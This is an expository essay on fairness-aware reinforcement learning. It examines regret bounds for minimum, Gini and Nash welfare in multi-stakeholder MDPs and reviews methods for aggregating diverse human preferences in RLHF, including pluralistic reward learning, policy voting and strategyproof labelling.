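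The learner can instead solve the program's dual, which swaps the roles of variables and constraints but has the same optimal value. For minimum welfare, the dual has about n + HS variables: a weight uᵢ for each stakeholder, and a bound on the weighted future reward for each state and step. It has infinitely many constraints, but the ellipsoid method can handle them if a quick test finds violated ones. To run this test, the learner finds, for each state, action and step, the plausible distribution that makes the weighted future reward largest, which is a small convex problem.

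The dual problem is to choose the weights that minimize the best weighted sum of values. In the two-action example with a known model, that sum is the larger of 10u and 5(1 − u). It is smallest at u = 1/3, where it equals 3.33, the highest minimum welfare.

For Nash welfare, the best weights are the reciprocals of the stakeholders' values. In the example, the values are 5 and 2.5, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. The dual in the paper's appendix excludes this solution because it also requires the weights to add up to at least 1. That requirement seems to be left over from minimum welfare, and the method works without it.

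Planning takes polynomial time for minimum and Nash welfare. For Gini welfare, the extended program has a constraint for each of the n! assignments of weights, so the dual has more than n! variables and planning takes time n^O(n). Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid infinite programs. They use one variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state, equal to the probability that the combination occurs. Limits on the transition probabilities then become linear constraints on finitely many variables. They do not apply this method to Gini welfare, but it should avoid the n^O(n) planning time, because the sorting test for a known MDP would work on their program unchanged.

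### The bounds on regret

Mandal and Gan prove that their algorithm's regret is at most Õ(nH^(n+1)S√(AT)) for Nash welfare and Õ(H²S√(AT)) for minimum and Gini welfare, where Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors.

All three results start from a bound for one stakeholder. An error in the transition probabilities at one step can affect the rewards of every later step. A stakeholder's values under two models therefore differ by at most H times the expected total error along the policy's path. The errors shrink like 1/√N with the number of visits N, and adding them up over T episodes gives H²S√(AT).

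Minimum welfare needs little more, since the minimum of a list cannot change by more than the largest change in any entry. The same holds for Gini welfare because its weights add up to 1. For Nash welfare, a lemma turns a difference of products into a sum of differences. If two stakeholders have values x₁ and x₂ under the favourable model and y₁ and y₂ under the true one, then

x₁x₂ − y₁y₂ = x₁(x₂ − y₂) + y₂(x₁ − y₁)

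No value exceeds H, so this is at most H(|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂|). With n stakeholders, the same argument gives a bound of H^(n−1) times the sum of n differences. Each difference adds up to H²S√(AT) over all episodes, so the total is nH^(n+1)S√(AT).

The power of H in these bounds depends on how states are counted. Mandal and Gan's appendix first relabels the states so that each belongs to a single step, which multiplies their number by H, and then reuses the letter S for the larger number. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) relabels states the same way but notes explicitly that S in its bound becomes SH. Read literally, Mandal and Gan's proof therefore gives nH^(n+2)S√(AT) for Nash welfare and H³S√(AT) for the other two in terms of the original states. The rates they state still seem attainable, because the process can move from a state at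 step h only to the S states of step h + 1, and the proof does not use this restriction. Ju and colleagues prove a bound for minimum welfare whose main term is H²S√(AT), with S counting the original states.

Mandal and Gan also show that for Nash welfare every algorithm has regret of order at least n(H/2)^n√(SAT) in some MDP. In their construction, all but two of the states form a tree with A branches at each node. The learner moves down to a leaf and takes an action there, which leads either to a good state, where every stakeholder gets a reward of 1 per step, or to a bad state, where every stakeholder gets 0. The process usually stays in that state for the rest of the episode. One combination of leaf and action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + Δ, and all the others do so with probability 1/2. A learner that misses the best combination loses about nΔ(H/2)^n in welfare per episode.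 There are about SA combinations, so if Δ is around √(SA/T), T episodes are too few to find the best one reliably. Multiplying the loss per episode by T gives the bound.

For minimum and Gini welfare, Mandal and Gan quote a known lower bound for a single reward function, √(HSAT). According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), T in that formula is the total number of steps. Mandal and Gan use T for the number of episodes, which contain HT steps in total, so in their notation the bound should be H√(SAT), which is larger.

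### How much of the growth is a matter of units

With ten steps and ten stakeholders, H^n is ten billion. But Nash welfare can be as large as H^n, so dividing each bound by the largest possible welfare gives a fairer comparison. In the tree, all stakeholders have identical rewards, so the exponential growth there cannot come from conflict between them.

| | Nash welfare | Minimum and Gini welfare |
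|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | nH^(n+1)S√(AT) | H²S√(AT) |
| Lower bound | n(H/2)^n√(SAT) | H√(SAT) |
| Largest possible welfare | H^n | H |
| Upper bound after division | nHS√(AT) | HS√(AT) |
| Lower bound after division | n2^(−n)√(SAT) | √(SAT) |

On this scale, the upper bound for Nash welfare is only n times the one for minimum welfare. The lower bound now shrinks as n grows, which leaves a gap of H·2^n·√S.

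The factor 2^n arises because everyone's value in the tree is about H/2. A simpler example removes it. Suppose all stakeholders but one get a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the learner does. Nash welfare is then H^(n−1) times the remaining stakeholder's value. The lower bound for a single reward function therefore gives a regret of order H^n√(SAT), or √(SAT) after dividing by H^n. This reduces the gap between the upper and lower bounds to a factor of nH√S, which has no exponential term.

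Mandal and Gan sketch an extension in which each of the n stakeholders chooses their own action. With A actions available to each, there are A^n joint actions to learn about, and the regret bound grows with A^(n/2), even after a change of units.

### Product or geometric mean

The geometric mean avoids the scaling problem, since doubling everyone's rewards doubles it. But it is very steep near zero. If nine stakeholders have a value of 1 and the tenth goes from 0 to 0.0001, the product rises from 0 to 0.0001, while the geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.40.

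Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, worked out how this affects regret in bandit problems. When rewards come from fixed distributions, their algorithm has regret of order T^((n−1)/n) with n stakeholders, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the number of actions. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this power of T, at least when n is no smaller than the logarithm of the number of actions. The rate is √T for two stakeholders, the same as for the product, and T^0.9 for ten. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 1,000 with two stakeholders and 250,000 with ten. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds with two stakeholders and ten billion times as many with ten.

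In their hard case, one stakeholder's only reward is tiny and hard to find. With ten stakeholders, 100 actions and a million rounds, nine stakeholders always get 1, while the tenth gets 0.0001 on average from one action and nothing from the rest. A million rounds are too few to find that action reliably. Choosing at random gives the tenth stakeholder only 1% of what is possible and lowers the geometric mean from 0.40 to 0.25, a serious loss in every round. Yet the product falls by less than 0.0001 per round. Regret for the product can therefore be low even when someone who has little to begin with suffers a large proportional loss.

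The same lower bound applies to Mandal and Gan's problem if the geometric mean replaces the product, because a bandit is an MDP with one state and one step. Cousins and colleagues' guarantees do not cover the geometric mean either, because they assume a welfare function of limited steepness.

Zhang and colleagues also considered rewards that an adversary may set differently in each round. Welfare in this setting depends on each round's rewards, not on long-run averages. If the learner sees only the rewards of the action it takes, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T for either the geometric mean or the product. Their proof for the geometric mean compares two environments. In both, one stakeholder always gets 1, while the other gets a reward from action a in 40% of rounds and from action b in 50%. The environments differ only in how often a and b would both yield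 a reward in the same round, which the learner never observes. Yet the best policy plays a 20% of the time in one environment and about 31% in the other. If the learner sees the rewards of all actions after each round, regret of order √T is possible again.

Later bandit papers have extended Nash welfare to other settings. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* covers several learners with restricted communication, and *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers pairwise comparisons, with a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3).

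### Other guarantees for full MDPs

Ju and colleagues avoid H^n by measuring regret in the sum of the logarithms of the values. Their bound is of order (n/ε)H²S√(AT), where ε is here a floor below which no stakeholder's value can fall. The bound depends on ε because the logarithm is steep near zero, and a floor of 0.01 makes the bound 100 times larger than a floor of 1. They note that this bound is not directly comparable with Mandal and Gan's, because they apply to different losses. Their method also covers α-fairness, a family of objectives that rank policies in the same way as the power means with p = 1 − α. The factor 1/ε then becomes 1/ε^α, so for floors below 1 the bound worsens as priority for the worst-off increases.

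They also treat offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of past data. Optimism would be dangerous because the learner gets no new data to correct a mistake. Instead, the learner subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each reward and maximises welfare under the estimated transition probabilities. The loss is at most 2n times a steepness factor times the uncertainty along the best fair policy's path, so the data need to cover what that policy would do, but not every alternative. For welfare functions that are steep near zero, the guarantee also requires every stakeholder's value to stay above a floor after the subtraction, which may not be possible when data are scarce. *FairDICE* (2025), a later paper on offline learning, still described directly optimising nonlinear objectives in this setting as "largely underexplored".

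*Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more general result for unknown transitions. It covers minimising convex functions of the occupancy measure or maximising concave ones. Its bound is of order LH³S^(3/2)√(AT), where L measures the steepness of the objective. This is looser than Mandal and Gan's rate for minimum and Gini welfare, but the objective may change between episodes. The result does not cover the product of values, which is not concave. The logarithm of the product is concave, but L is bounded only if values stay away from zero.

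### When only the total matters

For minimum welfare, Mandal and Gan also study a weaker notion of regret. It compares T times the best achievable minimum with the total that the worst-off stakeholder has received by the end:

T · W(π*) − minᵢ [Vᵢ(π₁) + … + Vᵢ(π_T)]

In the two-action example, a learner could play only a in every third episode and only b in the others. Each stakeholder would then average 3.33 per episode, the highest possible minimum, so the weaker regret would be zero. The original regret would be 3.33 per episode, because one stakeholder gets nothing in each episode. The weaker regret is appropriate only when the same people take part in every episode and care about their totals.

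The algorithm for this case treats the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each stakeholder, with a cap on the total. The payoff is

v + λ₁(V₁ − v) + … + λₙ(Vₙ − v)

where v is a target for the minimum. The policy player wants this number to be high and the weight player wants it low, so weight moves to stakeholders who fall short of the target. For fixed weights, the payoff is linear in the occupancy measure, and the policy player faces an ordinary problem with one reward function that changes between episodes. Existing algorithms can therefore play both sides. Averaged over many episodes, their choices approach an equilibrium, at which the worst-off stakeholder's average is the best achievable. The learner does not need to know the right target, since any upper bound such as H will do.

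The resulting regret is Õ(HS√(AT)), a factor of H better than for the original notion, provided n is at most S²A/log A. This improvement requires both bounds to count states in the same way. If S in the new bound counts relabelled states, the bound in terms of the original states is H²S√(AT), which is no better than the one Ju and colleagues prove for the stricter regret.

Both notions differ from the "Nash regret" of recent bandit papers such as *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) and *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026). Nash regret uses the geometric mean of a single reward across rounds, so it measures fairness between rounds, as if each round were a different person.

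## From known rewards to human feedback

Mandal and Gan's learner is given or observes every stakeholder's rewards as numbers, and their theory assumes nobody misreports them. This suits a charity that can count how many health messages a woman listens to, but it works less well for language models because people find it hard to score an answer and easy to say which of two they prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is widely used to train AI systems on such judgements. People compare pairs of outputs, an algorithm fits a reward function that predicts their choices, and the system learns a policy that scores well on that function. Standard RLHF fits a single reward function to everybody's comparisons, but Mandal and Gan's welfare functions need one for each stakeholder.

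### What pooled comparisons hide

The usual way to fit rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers option a to option b depends on the difference in reward:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

The model predicts that a response will be preferred 50% of the time over one with an equal reward, and 73% of the time over one whose reward is lower by 1. It treats disagreement between people as noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains what happens when people actually have different preferences. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. This happens because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average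 win rate equals its actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted rate. Pooling people's comparisons therefore applies the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, even if nobody chose to use it.

Real reward models can do worse than Borda because they use the same parameters to score every response. According to the survey, a linear reward model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers. Such a ranking violates Pareto optimality, one of the mildest of Mandal and Gan's axioms.

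*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what pooling loses. Half of the population ranks A above B above C, and the other half ranks them in reverse.

| Option | Reward to first half | Reward to second half | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

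Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first half picks A over B 62% of the time and the second half does so 38% of the time, so the pooled share is 50%, as it is for the other pairs. A model fitted to the pooled data therefore gives all three options the same reward, and the choice among them is random. If each comparison is labelled by half, an algorithm can fit a separate reward function for each half, and B then maximizes both minimum welfare and Nash welfare.

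The utilitarian sum still ties, so labels help only if the welfare function uses them. B's advantage also depends on having to pick one option. A coin toss between A and C gives each half an expected reward of 0.5, the same as B, so Mandal and Gan's welfare of expected values is equal for the two. In their work on reward functions, Zhong and colleagues avoid this tie by considering only deterministic policies.

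### Learning each stakeholder's rewards

The paper by Zhong and colleagues first circulated in March 2024, and they have since revised it. It covers a fixed set of comparisons, each with a label for the stakeholder it came from, who may be one person or a group with several annotators. They assume that stakeholder m's reward for action a in situation s is

Rₘ(s, a) = θₘ · φ(s, a) + C₀

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d known features, θₘ holds the stakeholder's weights on them, and C₀ is a constant. For a language model, the features could come from the last internal layer of a pretrained model. They also assume that all the weight vectors lie in a shared space of only r dimensions, which would hold if people differed only in how much they valued a few qualities, such as brevity and politeness. The algorithm estimates all stakeholders' weights jointly, so it can use everyone's comparisons to identify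 the shared qualities while still giving each stakeholder separate weights.

The algorithm then builds a confidence set around each stakeholder's estimated weights. For every policy, it computes the lowest welfare that any weights in those sets would give, and it picks the policy with the highest minimum. Like Ju and colleagues' offline method, the algorithm is cautious rather than optimistic because the data are fixed.

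With n comparisons from each of M stakeholders, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best by at most an amount of order

C* · √((r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor C* is large if the data say little about what the best policy would do. The same rate holds for Nash welfare (as a geometric mean), average welfare and minimum welfare.

Fitting each stakeholder separately would replace the first two terms with roughly d. With 1,000 features, 1,000 stakeholders and r = 3, joint estimation reduces the bound to a little over a quarter of its size under separate fitting, ignoring constants. The theorem still requires n to be much larger than d, so even with joint estimation, each stakeholder must supply thousands of comparisons in this example.

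In a simulation with 24 stakeholders in three clusters, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate fitting at every sample size. Pooling left a substantial gap even with 3,000 or more comparisons per stakeholder, and giving every stakeholder equal weight did not close it. Zhong and colleagues built the clusters so that no single reward function could represent them, so the simulation confirms that pooling can fail this way but doesn't show how often real disagreements have this form.

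Zhong and colleagues say that Mandal and Gan, like others before them, start from given reward functions, whereas their own method must infer them and account for the resulting uncertainty in the policy. Mandal and Gan's learner also has to discover transition probabilities. Zhong and colleagues don't need these for their main results because their main results cover one-step problems. An extension covers comparisons between whole sequences of actions.

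### The missing zero

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change its predictions. But the shift can change which policy maximizes Nash welfare. Zhong and colleagues set the zero point by assumption, adding the same constant C₀ to everyone's rewards and making it large enough to keep every value positive. They acknowledge that a different C₀ may lead to a different policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the C₀ they chose.

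A variant of their example shows that the choice of C₀ can change which option wins. Suppose that, before adding C₀, A gives the two halves 0.5 and −0.5, C gives them −0.5 and 0.5, and B gives each of them −0.1. With C₀ = 1, B has a product of 0.81 and the others have 0.75, so B wins. With C₀ = 1.5, B has 1.96 and the others have 2, so B loses. No amount of comparison data could show which constant is right. As C₀ grows, ranking options by Nash welfare becomes more like ranking them by the sum.

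Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards also undermines the main argument for Nash welfare, which is that its rankings don't depend on each person's units. In the original example, the rewards before adding C₀ could be 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for the first half and the reverse for the second. With C₀ = 2, B beats A by 4 to 3.75. If the first half's choices were more consistent, so that its fitted rewards were three times as large, A would beat B by 5.25 to 4. The first half would gain influence only because its rewards were rescaled while C₀ stayed the same.

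Zhong and colleagues also mention the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the stakeholders' gains over a baseline. If the baseline is a particular policy, comparisons can identify these gains, since the unknown constant cancels. But the method needs a policy that everyone prefers to the baseline, and no such policy exists in the original example if the baseline is B.

*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* uses the comparisons to set the zero point of each user's scores. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner repeatedly offers two options and sees only which one each user prefers. The paper assumes that every user has a favourite that beats each other option more than half the time. An option's score for a user is twice the probability that it beats that user's favourite, so the favourite scores 1 and an option that never beats it scores 0. The learner maximises the product of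 the users' expected scores.

In the example, the first half's scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.76 and 0.54. The product is 0.57 for B and 0.54 for A or C, so B is the best single option. But a coin toss between A and C gives each half an expected score of 0.77 and a product of 0.59, so the coin toss ranks above B, the compromise, under this rule. If people always chose consistently, every option except their favourite would score 0, even their second choice. The scores therefore depend on how reliably people choose as well as on how much they care.

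Learning the scores also adds regret. To find out how an option scores for a user, the learner must compare it with that user's favourite, which may be useless to everyone else. Detecting a difference of ε takes about 1/ε² such comparisons, while missing it adds about εT to the regret over T rounds. The regret from comparing and the regret from missing a difference balance when ε is about T^(−1/3), which gives a total of order T^(2/3). With K options and D users, the paper proves that every algorithm has regret of order at least T^(2/3) · min(K, D)^(1/3) in some instance, and its algorithms match the dependence on T up to logarithms. With numerical rewards, the regret for the product grows only as √T. Ignoring other factors, the regret over a million rounds is 1,000 with numerical rewards and 10,000 with comparisons.

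### Voting over policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) propose rules for choosing a collective policy that use only how each stakeholder ranks the policies. They point out that the zero and unit of a person's reward function can't be determined from their behaviour, and argue that the collective policy should not depend on either.

Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes instead of counting policies, because there are infinitely many. A policy's rank for a stakeholder is the share, by volume, of the set of valid occupancy measures that the stakeholder likes less. The Borda count adds up these ranks across stakeholders, while the max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest rank is highest. The researchers proved that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, about 37%, for every stakeholder, however many there are. The centre of mass of the set of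 occupancy measures gives one such policy.

In the two-action example from earlier sections, suppose the learner plays action a with the same probability x at every step. The first stakeholder then ranks the policy above a share x of all policies, and the second ranks it above a share 1 − x. The max-quantile rule picks x = 1/2, as Nash welfare does. Adding 0.5 to all of the second stakeholder's rewards, which moved the Nash policy to x = 1, does not change the max-quantile policy. The Borda count is less useful here because the two shares add up to 1 for every x.

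Some of the voting rules are hard to compute. For instance, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard if stakeholders approve only policies in their top eighth. The max-quantile rule needs only a series of linear programs once the volumes are known, and random sampling can estimate the volumes.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. With five stakeholders who each cared about a different warehouse, the max-quantile rule produced a Gini index of 0.02, where 0 means perfect equality. The utilitarian sum produced 0.44, and a rule that favours the worst-off produced 0.29. However, they gave the stakeholders random reward scales, which affect the policies that the sum and the worst-off rule choose. They did not test maximising Nash welfare, which selects the same policy whatever the scales, so the experiment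 doesn't show that voting improves on it.

Ranks leave out the strength of preferences, so someone who barely cares about the outcome counts as much as someone whose health depends on it. Volumes also depend on how the designer lists the actions. If action a in the two-action example appears twice under different names, policies that often play a fill more of the volume, and the max-quantile choice moves from x = 0.5 to about 0.71, although nobody's preferences or real options have changed. Such duplicates do not affect Nash welfare because it depends only on the values that policies can achieve.

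### When people misreport their preferences

All of these methods assume that people answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Kleine Buening, Gan, Mandal and colleagues, drops that assumption. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences.

They use an example with two labellers, the people who supply the comparisons, to show how one can gain by misreporting. Option a has half a unit of each of two features, while b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The first labeller values only the first feature, and the second labeller values only the second. With honest answers, a has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75, and the first labeller gets 0.5. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as they value the first, a's apparent total drops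 to 0.5. The algorithm then picks b, which gives the first labeller 0.75 and the second nothing. The same lie works under Nash welfare if the algorithm adds a positive constant c to everyone's rewards, since the products of the apparent rewards are then c(c + 0.5) for a and c(c + 0.75) for b.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, any strategyproof method, meaning one where no labeller can gain by lying, achieves at most 1/k of the best average welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes is strategyproof only if it always follows one particular voter. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while everyone's second choice is the same option, worth almost 1 to each. Following one labeller gives a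 total welfare of about 1, while choosing the shared second choice gives almost k.

Their remedy is approximately strategyproof. The algorithm estimates each labeller's weight on every feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously because the estimates are uncertain. A labeller whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The method relies on the strong assumption that policies can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. Under that assumption, with d features and n comparisons per labeller, the gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is large when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

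The stated loss in average welfare is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out logarithms and a similar coverage factor. The first term remains even with unlimited comparisons and shrinks only as more labellers take part. This bound is too optimistic for lopsided preferences, because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as k grows. If 60% of labellers put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put +3 on it, the average is 0.6 and the median is −1. The algorithm then supplies as little of the feature as possible, although supplying as much as possible would maximize average welfare. Adding labellers does not correct this error, which harms a minority with strong preferences.

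Mandal and Gan's later paper thus uses average welfare, which is equivalent to the utilitarian sum, as its objective rather than Nash welfare. The median method suits this objective because, when rewards are linear, average welfare depends only on the labellers' average weights, and the median can stand in for those. Nash welfare is the product of the labellers' values, which can't be calculated from their average weights alone.

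In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) study exactly strategyproof rules rather than estimating preferences. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, it tosses a coin between A and C, so it never picks the compromise. They measure welfare as the gain over choosing at random between two options, a zero point that can be identified from comparisons. These gains can be negative, which would be a problem for Nash welfare, but the researchers maximise a weighted sum instead and can add limits on the harm to any individual or group.

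### Social choice in alignment today

Despite its misleading name, the prominent method called "Nash learning from human feedback" is based on the Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. Training is set up as a game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the response that people are more likely to prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. In Hossain and colleagues' example of four people against six, maximizing Nash welfare divides the time 40 to 60, while Nash learning always selects the majority's action.

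The same equilibrium appears in Zhong and colleagues' method for preferences that no reward function can represent, such as cycles in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The algorithm averages the stakeholders' preferences for each pair of options. In the A, B and C example, every average is an even split, so every policy is an equilibrium and B has no advantage, even though the algorithm keeps the labels.

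Halpern and colleagues report that when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model closely and consistently, Nash learning has the smallest worst-case loss in average welfare possible for any method that uses anonymous comparisons. The worst-case loss for standard RLHF is at least about twice as large.

Anonymous comparisons are not enough to maximise Nash welfare. The survey describes results showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly and strongly divided. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, and an algorithm can then maximise any welfare function, given a way to set the zero point. So it is important to record which answers came from the same person, even if that person's group is unknown.

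Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that needs no labels. It infers from pooled comparisons how large the groups with different favourites could be, then gives each favourite a probability roughly in line with its group's share. They tested it on language models and recommendation tasks. But the method protects only first choices, so a compromise like B, which is nobody's favourite, isn't guaranteed any probability.

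Researchers have also applied welfare functions to language models. Zhong and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Bakker and colleagues used the power-mean family, which includes Nash welfare, to fine-tune a model to write statements that people with different views could agree on. Zhong and colleagues ran small simulations in their own experiments. They write that practical use would require scalable ways to estimate separate rewards and to optimise welfare over the vast range of responses a language model can give.
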